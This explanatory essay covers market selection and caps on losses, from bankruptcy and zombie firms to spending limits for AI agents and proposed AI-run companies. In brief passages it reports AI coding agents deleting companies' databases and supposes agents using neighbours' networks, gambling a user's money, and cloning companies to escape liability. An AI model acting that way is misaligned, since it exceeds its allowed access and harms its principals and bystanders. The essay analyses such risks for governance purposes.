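Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013), in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*, found much faster selection when investors could be wrong about many assets. In their calculation, an investor whose estimates of expected returns were off by 20% lost almost 95% of his wealth in about 25 years, or roughly 11% a year. When investors can be wrong about more assets, the gap in performance between them and accurate investors widens, and a wider gap takes less time to distinguish from luck. Both models deal with mistaken beliefs, which can still be coherent.

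### Betting markets among AI agents

Selection can be much faster when agents bet against one another and can lose everything. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) describes small betting markets among copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents' losses were not capped, so the results give a baseline for what selection can do without a cap.

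Each round had eight equally likely outcomes. Three agents received a clue that narrowed these to four. The clue was always right for one agent, wrong 10% of the time for another, and wrong 25% of the time for the third. The agents could see their own wealth and the previous round's odds, and decided how to divide their bets among the outcomes. Those who bet on the correct outcome shared the whole pool in proportion to their bets. Qian ran five of these markets for 40 rounds each.

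The best-informed agent finished with at least 99.9% of the wealth in all five. In four of them, the better-informed of the other two agents finished with more wealth than the other, and in the fifth they tied at zero.

Betting theory predicts a result this extreme. If agents divide their bets in proportion to their beliefs, the agent with the perfect clue should gain on the agent with the 10% error rate by a factor of about 1.38 in a typical round, enough for a thousandfold lead after 22 rounds. In a separate test, Qian asked agents for their probabilities and calculated how fast each agent's wealth would grow if it bet on them. The differences in growth closely matched the differences in how informative the probabilities were.

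But the market did not reward only information. Qian also ran markets in which two of the three agents received identical clues, and expected those two to finish with equal wealth. They did so in two of the four markets that produced a usable result, and finished far apart in the other two. The agents tended to bet everything they had, so if identical agents happened to choose different outcomes in one round, the one that chose wrongly could lose all its money and never recover. (The fifth market broke down because nobody had bet on the outcome that occurred.)

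The markets were tiny, and the agents were copies of a single model that differed in what they knew rather than in how coherent they were. Qian had to repeat the experiment because the program could read only 36% of the agents' answers in the first attempt and spread the remaining bets evenly. Still, the ruin of one of two identical agents is a clear example of selection removing an agent for bad luck.

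A cap would weaken both effects. Suppose each of the three agents started with $100 and could lose at most $1 a round. After 40 rounds, the worst-informed agent would still have at least $60. The best-informed agent could have at most $180 of the $300 in the market, or 60% instead of 99.9%. But one unlucky bet could no longer ruin an agent that was as well informed as its rival.

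## Who or what is removed when losses reach the cap

Losses select against bad decisions only if they remove the policy that produced them. When one of two identical agents in Qian's betting markets lost all its money, its policy survived because the other agent was still betting by the same rule. Something similar can happen whenever losses reach a cap. A bankruptcy ends a firm, but the owner may open another and run it the same way.

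| When losses reach the cap | What ends | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| A firm goes bankrupt and its owner starts another | The firm | The owner and the policy |
| A borrower hands over collateral but keeps earning a wage | The investment | The borrower, the wage and the policy |
| The state covers a state-owned firm's losses | Nothing | The firm, its managers and the policy |
| A software agent uses up its monthly budget | This month's spending | The agent and the policy, with a new budget next month |

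A policy can also change while its owner or account stays the same. The owner of a failed firm may have learned from the experience, and a developer can rewrite a software agent's instructions without closing its account. If a thousand firms use the same purchasing software, the bankruptcy of one leaves 999 copies running, but a single update could change them all.

Suppose a firm that follows a certain policy has a probability f of failing in any year, and a fraction r of the failed owners come back with a new firm and the same policy. The policy then loses a fraction f(1 − r) of its firms each year. If 20% of reckless firms and 10% of careful ones fail each year and nobody comes back, the ratio of reckless to careful firms halves in about six years. Halving takes about 13 years if half of the failed owners of each kind come back unchanged, and 68 years if nine in ten do.

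A legal limit on losses may raise f, as it seems to have done among limited-liability banks in the Depression. But it also raises r, because it protects the owner's other property and so makes a second attempt easier. Suppose that without a limit, 20% of reckless firms fail each year and no owner can afford to try again. With a limit, 30% fail but 60% of their owners return, so the reckless policy loses only 12% of its firms each year. If only a quarter of the owners return, it loses 22.5%, and the limit speeds up its decline.

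### Losing the collateral and keeping the wage

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that people with mistaken beliefs would lose their money to people with correct ones and eventually have no influence on markets. Cao (2014), in *Speculation and Financial Wealth Distribution under Belief Heterogeneity*, shows that this need not happen if people cannot bet their future wages.

In Cao's main example, two groups earn wages and trade a single asset. The asset pays 1 in good periods and 0.2 in bad ones, and good and bad periods are equally likely. The pessimists know this, but the optimists think 90% of periods are good. At Cao's discount rate, the asset's future payments are worth 11.4 on the correct belief and about 17.5 on the optimists' belief. The optimists are mistaken about the odds, but they are coherent because they maximise expected utility.

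In Cao's model, people can pledge only the asset. A borrower whose bet fails hands over the asset, owes nothing more, can trade again in the same period, and can use the next wage to make a new bet. If people could instead pledge all their future wages, the optimists would keep betting on good periods and their consumption would shrink towards zero.

Cao proves that everyone survives, in the sense that their consumption never falls below some positive level. A borrower could always default and live on wages alone, so no plan that a borrower chooses can be worth less than that. And nobody can ever consume more than the whole economy produces, which limits how far future consumption could make up for having very little now. If e is the lowest wage, E is total output and β is the weight people give to the next period relative to this one, consumption c must satisfy

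u(c) ≥ [u(e) − βu(E)] / (1 − β)

This guarantee can be extremely weak. In Cao's example, the optimists' wage is 3, total output is 104, β is 0.95 and utility is the logarithm of consumption, so the formula guarantees them consumption of only about 10⁻²⁹ per period. They consume far more in the simulations. When nobody can borrow, they consume roughly their wage plus the payments from the asset.

How wealthy the optimists become depends on how much they can borrow. Suppose a share costs $100 and is equally likely to be worth $130 or $60 next year. An optimist with $100 buys as many shares as possible. Lenders will lend no more than $60 per share, the least a share can be worth, and a regulator may set a lower limit. Ignoring interest, the optimist ends up with the following amounts.

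| Borrowing allowed per share | Shares bought | Wealth after a good year | Wealth after a bad year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $130 | $60 | $95 |
| $30 | 1.43 | $143 | $43 | $93 |
| $60 | 2.5 | $175 | $0 | $87.50 |

The strictest rule, which bans borrowing, leaves optimists with the most money on average because it prevents the largest bets. In Cao's simulations, optimists who can borrow freely against the asset repeatedly lose everything and start again from their wages, so they usually have little financial wealth. Optimists who cannot borrow cut their spending to buy more of the asset and eventually own most of it. Their buying also pushes up its price, which makes them wealthier. The asset's price becomes less stable as a result, with the standard deviation of its return rising from 0.026 with full borrowing to 0.071 with none.

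A failed bet in this model wipes out an account balance without changing anyone's beliefs, partly because Cao assumes that nobody learns from losses. He notes that slow learning would give similar results. Some other models ban defaulters from financial markets. Letting them return at once makes default more tempting, so lenders have to restrict borrowing further, which protects people from their mistakes.

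The main results changed little between versions. Cao had already found in a 2013 working paper, *Belief Heterogeneity, Collateral Constraint, and Asset Prices*, that people with mistaken beliefs survive and that tighter regulation makes them wealthier. That paper was mainly about asset prices. Cao's (2018) published version in *The Economic Journal* gives more prominence to wealth and concludes that whether Friedman's prediction holds depends on how restricted the market is. The working paper also gives a reason not to expect large effects. When Cao applied the model to US economic data, the borrowing limits seldom mattered, and asset prices behaved much as they would have without limits.

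It isn't obvious that a market should remove optimists, since it would do so by taking their future income. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to rank markets when people disagree about the odds, and describes circumstances in which limits on borrowing or trading are desirable.

Cao's proof assumes that people maximise expected utility, but exploitable people could survive for much the same reason. A seller who ran the courier scheme on a wage earner could take this month's savings but would have no claim on next month's wages.

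### Firms that lenders keep alive

The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term soft budget constraint for the expectation that someone will refill a budget after losses. He was writing about state-owned firms in socialist economies, which could usually count on subsidies, tax relief or new credit when they lost money. A manager who expects a rescue has less reason to avoid losses, and if the rescue comes, both the manager and the firm stay in business. The courier agent's budget is strict within each month but soft over a year if the firm pays in another $200 every month without asking how the agent used the last $200.

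Private lenders can also keep failing firms in business. *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap, 2008) describes how many borrowers could no longer repay their banks after share prices fell by about 60% in the early 1990s and commercial land prices began a ten-year fall of about 50%. But a bank that called in a bad loan would probably have to write off some of its capital, and many banks were already close to the legal minimum.

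The rules rewarded banks for delaying the recognition of losses. If a bank left a troubled loan of ¥100 million unchanged, it usually had to classify the loan as "at risk" and set aside ¥70 million. If it eased the terms, for example by cutting the interest rate, it could use a milder classification and set aside at most ¥15 million. Banks also hoped that the borrowers would recover or that the government would rescue them.

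These banks were in effect gambling with capped losses, since the government guaranteed their deposits. The New England bankers who had property in a wife's name also renewed more bad loans than other bankers. A cap on a lender's losses can therefore weaken selection among its borrowers, even if the borrowers have no special protection.

Caballero and colleagues looked for subsidised firms by calculating the interest that each listed firm would have owed at the lowest plausible rates. A firm that paid less than this was probably receiving help from its bank, and the researchers called such firms zombies. By the early 2000s, zombies made up about 30% of the firms they studied and held about 15% of the total assets.

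The zombies also hurt their healthy competitors by holding on to workers and customers. Caballero and colleagues estimate that healthy firms would have invested more if zombies had remained as rare as in earlier years, with the shortfall ranging from 4% to 36% a year depending on the industry. They also cite studies finding that in many Japanese industries, the firms that closed were more productive than those that survived. But other research they cite found that selection had not stopped completely. At least among small firms, poor performers still paid higher interest and were more likely to close.

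More recent studies mostly identify zombies by their profits rather than by subsidised loans, so their figures are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Andler (2026), in *Zombie Firms and Productivity*, counts French firms at least ten years old whose earnings have not covered their interest payments for three years in a row. They make up 3.7% of mature French-owned firms and employ about 8% of those firms' workers. A zombie has an 81% chance of still being one a year later. Andler found only limited evidence that zombies slow the growth of healthy firms. Industries with more zombies also had fewer new firms and fewer bankruptcies, but the link with new firms became inconclusive after he controlled for both industry and year.

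The productivity loss may have been larger in Canada. Amundsen, Lafrance-Cooke and Leung (2025) report in *Did the COVID-19 pandemic zombify the economy?* that productivity in 2019 could have been up to 5% higher if zombie firms had closed.

Lenders do not protect zombie firms indefinitely. Ben Hassine and Le Grand, in *The challenge of zombie firms for insolvency procedures*, found that the most troubled French zombies went bankrupt, and more than half of those had become zombies only two years earlier.

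### Founders with a safety net

Protection can also affect who starts a business. Before 2001, unemployed people in France lost their benefits if they started a firm, even if it soon failed. A reform let them keep their remaining benefits for up to three years. If the business brought in less than their full benefits while it was running, they received the difference.

Suppose someone on benefits of €1,200 a month is thinking of opening a shop that is equally likely to earn €2,600 or nothing. Before the reform, the owner would have made €1,300 on average and risked having no income. After it, the owner would receive €1,900 on average and never less than €1,200. The reform helps only people who are unsure what they would earn, because someone sure to earn more than €1,200 would gain nothing from it and someone sure to earn less would still have no reason to open the shop.

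Such people might be capable but cautious, like the borrowers who drop out when interest rates rise in Stiglitz and Weiss's model. Or they might be poor judges of a business, in which case the risk of losing their benefits had rightly discouraged them. In *Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?*, Hombert, Schoar and colleagues (2020) tried to find out which kind the reform attracted. They compared 290 industries between 1999 and 2005, expecting unemployed founders to enter mostly those where sole proprietorships were common.

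In the quarter of industries most exposed to the reform, the number of new firms rose by 12 to 14 percentage points more than in the least exposed quarter. The new firms did not seem worse. On average, about 25% of new firms hired someone and 16% closed within two years, and neither rate changed significantly in the most exposed industries relative to the least exposed.

The extra firms made up only about an eighth of new firms in the most exposed industries, so some could have done poorly without much effect on the averages. Hombert and colleagues therefore estimated the extra firms' outcomes separately. They estimated that about 10% of the extra firms closed within two years, compared with 17% of firms that would have started anyway, but that the extra firms were about 7 percentage points less likely to hire. Both estimates are based on differences that were not statistically significant,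 and both assume that the reform caused all the additional growth in the exposed industries.

The closure rate is weaker evidence than it looks because the benefits lasted up to three years, so a poor business might have survived for two years only because they covered its owner's living costs. The founders' education and hiring plans did not worsen either, but the later survey covered firms founded in the first half of 2002, before the main campaign to publicise the reform began that September.

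Insurance protected founders' income, but their firms could still fail. Small existing firms in the most exposed industries lost about 8,000 jobs a year to new firms, which created between 9,000 and 24,000. Workers at young firms produced about €7,000 more a year than workers at the shrinking firms, and this gap did not narrow after the reform. Insurance therefore brought in more founders, with no clear sign that they were worse at running a business.

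### French firms in the pandemic

In 2020, the French government protected the firms themselves. It guaranteed most of the value of new bank loans, paid much of the wages of workers whose hours had been cut, gave grants to small businesses and postponed taxes. Bankruptcies fell by 36% that year despite the pandemic, whereas they had risen by 14% in 2009, when the economy shrank by 2.9%.

Cros, Epaulard and Martin (2021), in *Will Schumpeter Catch Covid-19?*, examined whether this support had changed which firms failed. They studied about 1.1 million firms with 1 to 249 employees. Low productivity, heavy debt and a shortage of cash predicted failure in 2020 much as they had in 2019. Zombie firms were still about three times as likely to fail as other mature firms.

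| | Failure rate in 2019 | Failure rate in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Zombie firms | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Other mature firms | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Cros and colleagues conclude that selection was partly in hibernation but not distorted. Bankruptcy reduced the number of zombies relative to other mature firms by about 1.5% in 2019 and 1.1% in 2020. Selection slowed because its speed depends on the difference between the two groups' failure rates, not on their ratio. If both rates had fallen by nine-tenths, zombies would still have been three times as likely to fail, but selection would almost have stopped.

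This distinction also helps explain why later results look less reassuring. Andler found that zombies' extra risk of failure fell sharply in 2020 and had not fully recovered by 2023, even though zombies' share of the few firms that failed rose. Their share of employment rose by about one percentage point to a peak of 9% in 2022, then fell to 8% in 2023.

Support would have done more damage if it had mainly helped weak firms. Guerini, Nesta and colleagues (2024), in *Zombification of the economy?*, simulated French firms' finances during the lockdowns with and without government help. They found that the help rescued healthy firms that were short of cash and did not disproportionately benefit less productive ones. But they report that in Portugal, less productive firms were more likely to take support and gained most from the fall in closures.

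Many French business failures may only have been postponed. BNP Paribas cites a central bank estimate that about 50,000 bankruptcies were "missing" between 2020 and 2023. The Banque de France's *Business failures* put the total for 2025 at 68,564, 15.5% above the average for 2010–2019. But France also has more firms than it used to. Groupe BPCE calculates that 1.1% of them failed in 2025, the same proportion as in 2019 and up from 0.5% in 2021. The group attributes part of the rise to delayed failures. Some of the other protected firms may have recovered or closed without going bankrupt.

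The support therefore kept some worse firms in business, along with many better ones, for at least a few years. It is harder to judge whether it also kept worse decision-makers in business, because failure statistics count firms. An owner who closes one firm and opens another appears as one closure and one new business.

### What productivity can reveal about coherence

Productivity is only a rough proxy for good decisions, and a poor one for coherence. A shop may be unproductive because customers no longer come to its street, and a manufacturer may be profitable even though its purchasing manager has circular preferences.

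A small money pump would barely show up in the figures from Cros and colleagues. The average firm in their 2019 sample had eight employees, and average productivity was about €67,000 per worker. If an agent like the courier agent cost such a firm €60 a month, the firm would lose €720 a year, or €90 per worker. The standard deviation of productivity between firms was €50,000 per worker.

In their estimates for 2019, each additional €1,000 of productivity per worker was associated with about 0.9% lower odds of bankruptcy. If that relationship were causal, losing €90 per worker would raise the annual failure rate from 1.28% to about 1.281%, or roughly one extra bankruptcy a year for every 100,000 firms with this kind of incoherence. Bankruptcy would therefore remove very few firms because of it, even if owners were liable for every debt.

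## How a principal's cap differs from a legal limit

A principal's cap, such as the courier agent's $200 monthly limit, blocks the next payment while the firm is still solvent, whereas bankruptcy, a legal limit, takes effect only once a firm can no longer pay its debts. The two usually differ in five ways.

| | Legal limit | Principal's cap |
|---|---|---|
| Excess loss | Falls on creditors or victims | Never occurs, if the cap blocks the payment |
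| Gains | The owner keeps them in full | Shrink along with the stake |
| Who chooses the amount | Mostly the owner it protects | The party whose money is at risk |
| When it applies | After the harm | Before each transaction |
| What it brings to light | An insolvency | A refused payment |

### Blocking a loss or passing it on

Suppose a software agent mistakenly orders $2,000 of useless advertising. If its user has set a $200 limit and the payment system checks it, the order fails and nobody loses anything. Suppose instead that there is no limit and the agent is buying on credit for a company that has only $200. The seller runs the advertisements, the company goes bankrupt, and the seller never receives $1,800 of what it is owed. The company's owner loses no more than $200 in either case.

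A spending limit prevents only the losses an agent would cause by spending. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, mention incidents in which AI coding agents deleted companies' working databases with a single command. Deleting a database costs nothing, so even a limit of zero would not have prevented these incidents. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household agent that speeds up the internet connection by using the neighbours' networks, one of which belongs to a defence contractor. To prevent such harm, a principal has to limit what the agent can do as well as what it can spend. In Arbel, Goldstein and Salib's scheme, one copy of an agent might be able to inspect network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100.

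Legal limits raise a different problem when someone can cause more harm than they can pay for. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof, because a victim who wins in court still cannot collect the full amount. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed how this affects the care people take.

Suppose a firm stores chemicals, with a 2% chance each year of a leak that would do $1 million of harm to its neighbours. Safer tanks would cost $5,000 a year and halve that chance. They would prevent $10,000 of harm a year on average, so they are worth buying. But if the firm has only $100,000 in assets, that is the most it can lose in a leak. The tanks would then save it only $1,000 a year on average, so it doesn't buy them.

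The incentive also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, the firm must pay for any leak, whereas under a negligence rule it must pay only if it failed to take reasonable care, so buying the tanks frees it from liability.

| Firm's assets | Yearly saving from the tanks under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| $300,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 |
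| $600,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |

Since the tanks cost $5,000, the firm with $300,000 buys them only under the negligence rule, and the firm with $600,000 buys them under either rule. Shavell showed more generally that people stay careful at lower levels of wealth under a negligence rule than under strict liability.

Limited assets can also keep a business going when its harm outweighs its profit. Suppose storing the chemicals earns $12,000 a year before accident costs, while the safer tanks and the average harm that remains with them cost $15,000 a year in total. A firm that had to pay the full $15,000 would close. The firm with $100,000 in assets expects to pay only $2,000 a year for leaks, so it stays open and keeps the remaining $10,000.

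### Lenders and neighbours

A bank that has lent this firm $50,000 also stands to lose from a leak, because it would have to share the firm's assets with the neighbours. If the bank expected to lose nearly the whole loan, a 2% chance of a leak would cost it almost $1,000 a year on average. The bank can add that amount to the interest and offer to take half of it off if the firm buys the tanks. Legal scholars call such a lender an adjusting creditor.

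The neighbours are non-adjusting creditors, meaning that they have a claim on the firm after a leak but had no chance to set terms beforehand. Tax authorities and, in practice, many suppliers with small invoices are in much the same position. The bank can protect itself at the neighbours' expense by taking the firm's equipment as collateral. It then collects before they do and has less reason to ask about the tanks.

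Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, found evidence that companies respond to these incentives. They studied a 1998 US Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*, which made it harder to hold a parent company liable for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. Parents gained more protection where federal courts had previously applied a broader liability rule. Subsidiaries of those parents increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9% relative to other subsidiaries. The increase seems to have come from lower spending on pollution control, since production did not rise. This resembles the firm that does without the safer tanks, although environmental regulation still applied to these plants and may have kept the effect small.

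### What happens to the gains

Someone with $20,000 is considering an investment that is equally likely to rise or fall by half. If they form a company that borrows another $80,000 and invests the full $100,000, a rise earns them $50,000 and a fall costs them only $20,000. They gain $15,000 on average, at the expense of lenders who have not charged for the risk.

Suppose this person gives the $20,000 to an agent who is not allowed to borrow. The agent can gain or lose only $10,000, and the average is zero. Limiting the stake shrinks the gain and the loss in the same proportion, so it cannot make a bad investment look good.

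A principal can also tell an agent to stop once it has lost a certain amount, which limits the agent's losses but also its chances to recover them. Suppose the agent makes two bets in turn, each equally likely to win or lose $20,000, and must stop if it is $20,000 down. It can no longer finish $40,000 down, but it also can't win back a first loss, as it otherwise would half the time. The average result is zero with or without the order. The order doesn't pass losses to anyone else, so the agent doesn't get the free protection that an indebted owner gets.

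### Who sets the cap and when it applies

In many countries, a founder can set up a company with almost no capital. The law limits the founder's losses to the amount they invest, but the founder chooses that amount. A bank may respond by asking the founder to guarantee the company's loan personally, whereas a passer-by injured by the company's van had no chance to ask for a guarantee beforehand.

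The party who pays controls a principal's cap. An employer can allow a new buyer $200 and an experienced one $20,000, and change both figures the next day. But the employer will mostly think about its own losses. Someone who gives the household agent in Arbel and colleagues' story $100 to spend on equipment has no financial reason to worry about the neighbours' networks, unless the law makes that person liable for the harm.

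A principal's limit works as a cap only if it takes effect before the agent commits the money. If an agent exceeds a private limit but the seller reasonably believed the agent had authority, the principal may still owe the full amount. Payment systems for software agents deal with this by attaching the limit to the payment, as in two sets of technical rules published in September 2025.

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol. When a user agrees to a purchase, a payment company issues a token, a temporary substitute for the card details. The token is valid for one checkout with a specified merchant, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. If the merchant tries to charge more than the maximum or use the token for another sale, the payment should fail.

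Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. If the user is present, they approve a specific basket of goods at a specific price. If they will be away, they can sign a mandate in advance that describes what they want, the conditions for buying it and when the permission expires. The mandate can restrict the agent to certain merchants or products and can require it to get the user's approval before buying.

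These checks would stop an agent from paying the wrong merchant or spending more than the user allowed. They would do less about the courier scheme, because the seller might be approved and a limit of $100 per purchase would let every $2 switching fee through, however many rounds the seller ran. A monthly limit would eventually stop the fees. A person who had to approve each swap would probably notice the scheme by the third one, but would also lose much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

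Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual ways of keeping a human agent in line, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may work poorly for software that acts at great speed and scale and makes decisions people cannot interpret. An automatic limit avoids part of this difficulty because it operates as fast as the agent, while human approval is slower. But the limit can't stop a permitted purchase that makes no sense.

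### An insolvency and a refused payment

Insolvency is public, but it comes late and can have many causes. A liquidator examining the bankrupt advertiser would find an empty account and a long list of creditors, but might never discover which decision emptied the account. If the company was already failing for other reasons, the $2,000 order might not stand out.

A refused payment shows which agent tried to pay, how much, to which seller and when, while the principal still has most of the money. Arbel and colleagues propose a scheme in which every action carries a digital signature, so an investigator can trace it to a particular permission and then to whoever granted it.

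Somebody has to check the record of refused payments, because an agent whose payment fails may try a cheaper seller or wait for next month's budget. A refusal may also show only that the limit was too low, as when an agent finds an excellent $250 contract and cannot buy it. Whether a principal can use such records to replace the right agents is a separate question. A spending limit at least creates the record early, whereas a company's legal limit may leave no trace until its creditors stop getting paid.

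### Caps that combine features of both

Under US federal law, a credit-card holder is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised spending. If a thief spends $2,000, the bank or the merchant bears at least $1,950. This cap resembles a legal limit in that the excess loss falls on another party, but the bank can respond much as a principal would, by adjusting its fees or refusing a suspicious payment before the thief gets the goods.

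The rule weakens the customer's reason to be careful. A precaution that lowers the yearly chance of a $2,000 theft by one percentage point prevents an average of $20 in losses a year but saves the customer only 50 cents. But the customer gains nothing from a theft, so the rule doesn't encourage gambling.

The $50 rule may not protect a customer from an agent's bad purchases. It covers use of the card by someone without authority, and a customer who told an agent to buy flights has given it authority. If the agent then picks an absurdly expensive flight within its limits, the bank could reasonably argue that the charge was authorised. A signed mandate protects the customer when an agent exceeds its instructions, but in this case it would make the bank's argument easier to prove and could leave the customer with the loss.

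Fixed budgets can also encourage gambling if the agent benefits only from success. Kolt discusses a user who asks an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months. Suppose the agent cares only about reaching the target. It would then prefer a 5% chance of producing $1 million and a 95% chance of losing everything to a plan that is certain to produce $150,000. The gamble would leave the user with $50,000 on average.

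Paying a share of the gains has a similar effect. Suppose a user gives an agent $1,000 and pays its developer a fifth of any profit. A safe investment earns $100, while a risky one is equally likely to gain or lose $1,000.

| | Developer's average gain | User's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Safe investment | $20 | $80 |
| Risky investment | $100 | −$100 |

The budget limits the user's loss to $1,000, but the developer bears none of that loss. The students in Füllbrunn and Luhan's experiment likewise earned a share of their clients' gains without bearing any of the losses. If the developer also had to cover a fifth of the losses, it would choose the safe investment.

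Losses can also stay far below every cap and still be large in total. Suppose a million people use the same model to do their shopping, and a flaw costs each of them 50 cents a month. Finding it would take each user an hour of checking accounts, which they value at $30. Since the flaw costs each user only $6 a year, it is sensible for them not to check, but together they lose $6 million a year. A $200 cap makes no difference because nobody gets near it. A dishonest seller may even learn from the cap to take a little from everyone, since this triggers no refusals.

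The company that supplies the model, or a payment firm that sees all the transactions, could find the flaw for far less than $6 million. But although each user is a principal with a working cap, the party best placed to correct the policy may lose nothing from the flaw.

### Companies run by AI agents

Some lawyers now propose giving AI agents a legal limit of their own. Arbel and colleagues would create the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that AI agents run and humans own. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Their main aim is to identify who is responsible when many short-lived copies of different models work together. Any action bearing the company's digital signature would count as the company's, and a public register would name its human owner.

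The scheme uses both kinds of cap. The AI manager limits what the company's other agents may do and spend. A public register could also record limits on an agent's authority, so a seller could check whether the agent may commit the company to $10,000. The human owner would normally have limited liability to people outside the company.

Arbel and colleagues give two reasons for this protection. They argue that making owners pay would not deter harm that the owners could not practically have prevented, and that protection would encourage people to register their agents instead of running them anonymously. Owners would still lose their stake, and existing law would make them liable for more if they had put too little capital into the company, mixed its money with their own, used it to hide a fraud or ordered the harmful act. Arbel and colleagues are open to stronger liability, including unlimited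 liability, if experience shows a need for it.

The argument about prevention overlooks that an owner who cannot supervise an agent's every decision still decides whether to use it, what work to give it and how much capital to commit to it. In the chemical example, unlimited liability would have closed a business that did more harm than good, even if the owner could not make the tanks safer.

Arbel and colleagues also expect selection to make these companies coherent. If an AI manager gives broad powers to agents with conflicting goals, the agents will race to spend the company's money on their own projects, and the company will run out of money for the computing power it needs. Over time, the survivors should be companies that pursue consistent goals and therefore respond to legal penalties.

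This is plausible for violent internal conflict, which could empty an account in days, but less convincing for a small money pump. An A-corp with $50,000 that broke even apart from losing $60 a month to the pump would last almost 70 years, and one that earned more than it lost could last indefinitely. Coherence would not make the survivors prudent either. A perfectly coherent A-corp with $100,000 would turn down the $5,000 tanks for the same reason as the human-run firm.

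Copying strengthens the objection. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports that two researchers warn such companies could hold corporate rights while escaping accountability by cloning themselves. Suppose an owner puts $1 million into one company that runs ten delivery robots. An accident could cost the owner the whole $1 million. If the owner instead splits the money equally among ten companies, the same accident costs at most $100,000, and the other nine companies keep running the same software.

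Arbel and colleagues reply that registration fees and capital requirements would discourage such splitting, and that AT&T has not split itself into millions of subsidiaries. But human owners have split up risky businesses, and software would make such an arrangement easier to run. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case that Arbel and colleagues cite, an injured pedestrian sued a man who ran his taxis through ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The court held that the pedestrian's complaint, as it stood, did not justify making the owner pay personally.

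Arbel and colleagues recognise that victims like this pedestrian cannot choose whom they deal with. Their examples are people hit by an AI-driven vehicle and people whose property is damaged by a drone. Partly for this reason, they think the law should eventually require agents that act in public to work through a registered A-corp. That would help victims find someone to sue, but it would not give the A-corp more money to pay them.

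### Delaware's draft law

Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered, is considering a real version of the idea. The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, with a single owner and an AI agent as its manager. An AIC would need a state committee's approval, could operate only as a test lasting up to 24 months, and could not be a bank.

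The bill's main drafter told Spotlight Delaware that companies would join the programme for the liability shield. Asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he conceded that it could but doubted that any company would try.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, defend the plan as a way to give autonomous software "a recognizable legal identity" so that people can sue it. They argue that the same activity will otherwise move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. Both have a stake in the plan, since Nay's company leads the partnership developing the framework and Patibanda-Sanchez is the Secretary of State who would chair the committee.

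The draft would change an ordinary legal limit so that some of the protection that usually comes after harm applies beforehand. The Secretary of State, rather than the owner, would set the minimum capital. An AIC would have to hold at least that much in cash or similar assets, and its total assets would have to exceed its debts by more than that amount. Before dealing with another business, it would have to disclose that its owner has a liability shield. Officials could suspend a test if they had reasonable grounds to think the company was about to break the law.

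They mainly help the AIC's trading partners, who can ask for better terms or refuse to deal with it. The draft defines these partners as organisations rather than individuals. An applicant must describe the risks to everyone else, but a bystander would still have no say in the terms.

The draft leaves unclear how firmly it would cap the owner's loss. Suppose the minimum capital is $100,000, and an AIC with $150,000 in cash causes $1 million of harm. The draft makes the debt the company's alone and protects an owner whose company had enough capital at the time. But it also obliges the owner to keep the company adequately capitalised, and lets creditors enforce that duty. After the accident, the company would need about another $950,000 to meet the minimum. The owner would pay for most of the harm if a court applied the duty literally, but victims could recover only the $150,000 if the court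 gave priority to the owner's protection.

Other people might also learn little from a failure. The AI manager would have to keep a signed record of every action, and the owner would have to keep the company's records for at least two years after the test. But records that the company submitted to the state would be exempt from public disclosure. Quinn (2026) identifies this as a transparency concern in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. Other firms might therefore keep using an agent even though an owner and a regulator knew exactly why it had failed.

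When Quinn wrote in November 2026, the bill was still a draft that nobody had introduced in the legislature. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan in October. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) describes a similar bill for AI-operated companies, which President Javier Milei sent to Argentina's Senate in May.

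### What insurers could change

Compulsory insurance could reduce the judgment-proof problem. The chemical firm with $100,000 would not buy full cover voluntarily, because a fair premium would be $20,000 a year and it expects to pay only $2,000 a year without insurance. If the law required full cover, the firm would be willing to spend $5,000 on the safer tanks, because they would cut its premium to $10,000. The tanks and the premium would together cost $15,000, more than the $12,000 the firm earned, so it would close. This works only if the insurer can observe which tanks the firm uses, because charging every firm the same premium would give none of them a reason to take care.

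Insurance for AI agents is at an early stage. Xu and colleagues note that AI service suppliers often refuse responsibility for the wider damage their products cause, and that existing cyber insurance mostly covers events such as data breaches and outages. Businesses therefore have a person approve what the agent does, which reduces the savings from automation.

An insurance contract also contains caps. In the version Xu and colleagues use, the policyholder bears the first D dollars of a loss S, the insurer's cover stops at a limit C, and the policyholder keeps a share ρ of the covered part. The insurer pays

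(1 − ρ) × min(max(S − D, 0), C)

Suppose an agent causes a $50,000 loss under a policy with a $5,000 deductible, a $30,000 limit and a 10% share for the policyholder. The insurer pays $27,000 and the policyholder bears the other $23,000. Because of the deductible, the policyholder pays for small losses, so the insurance would not absorb a steady run of them like the courier agent's. The limit protects the insurer, and any loss above it falls on the policyholder, or on the victims if the policyholder can't pay.

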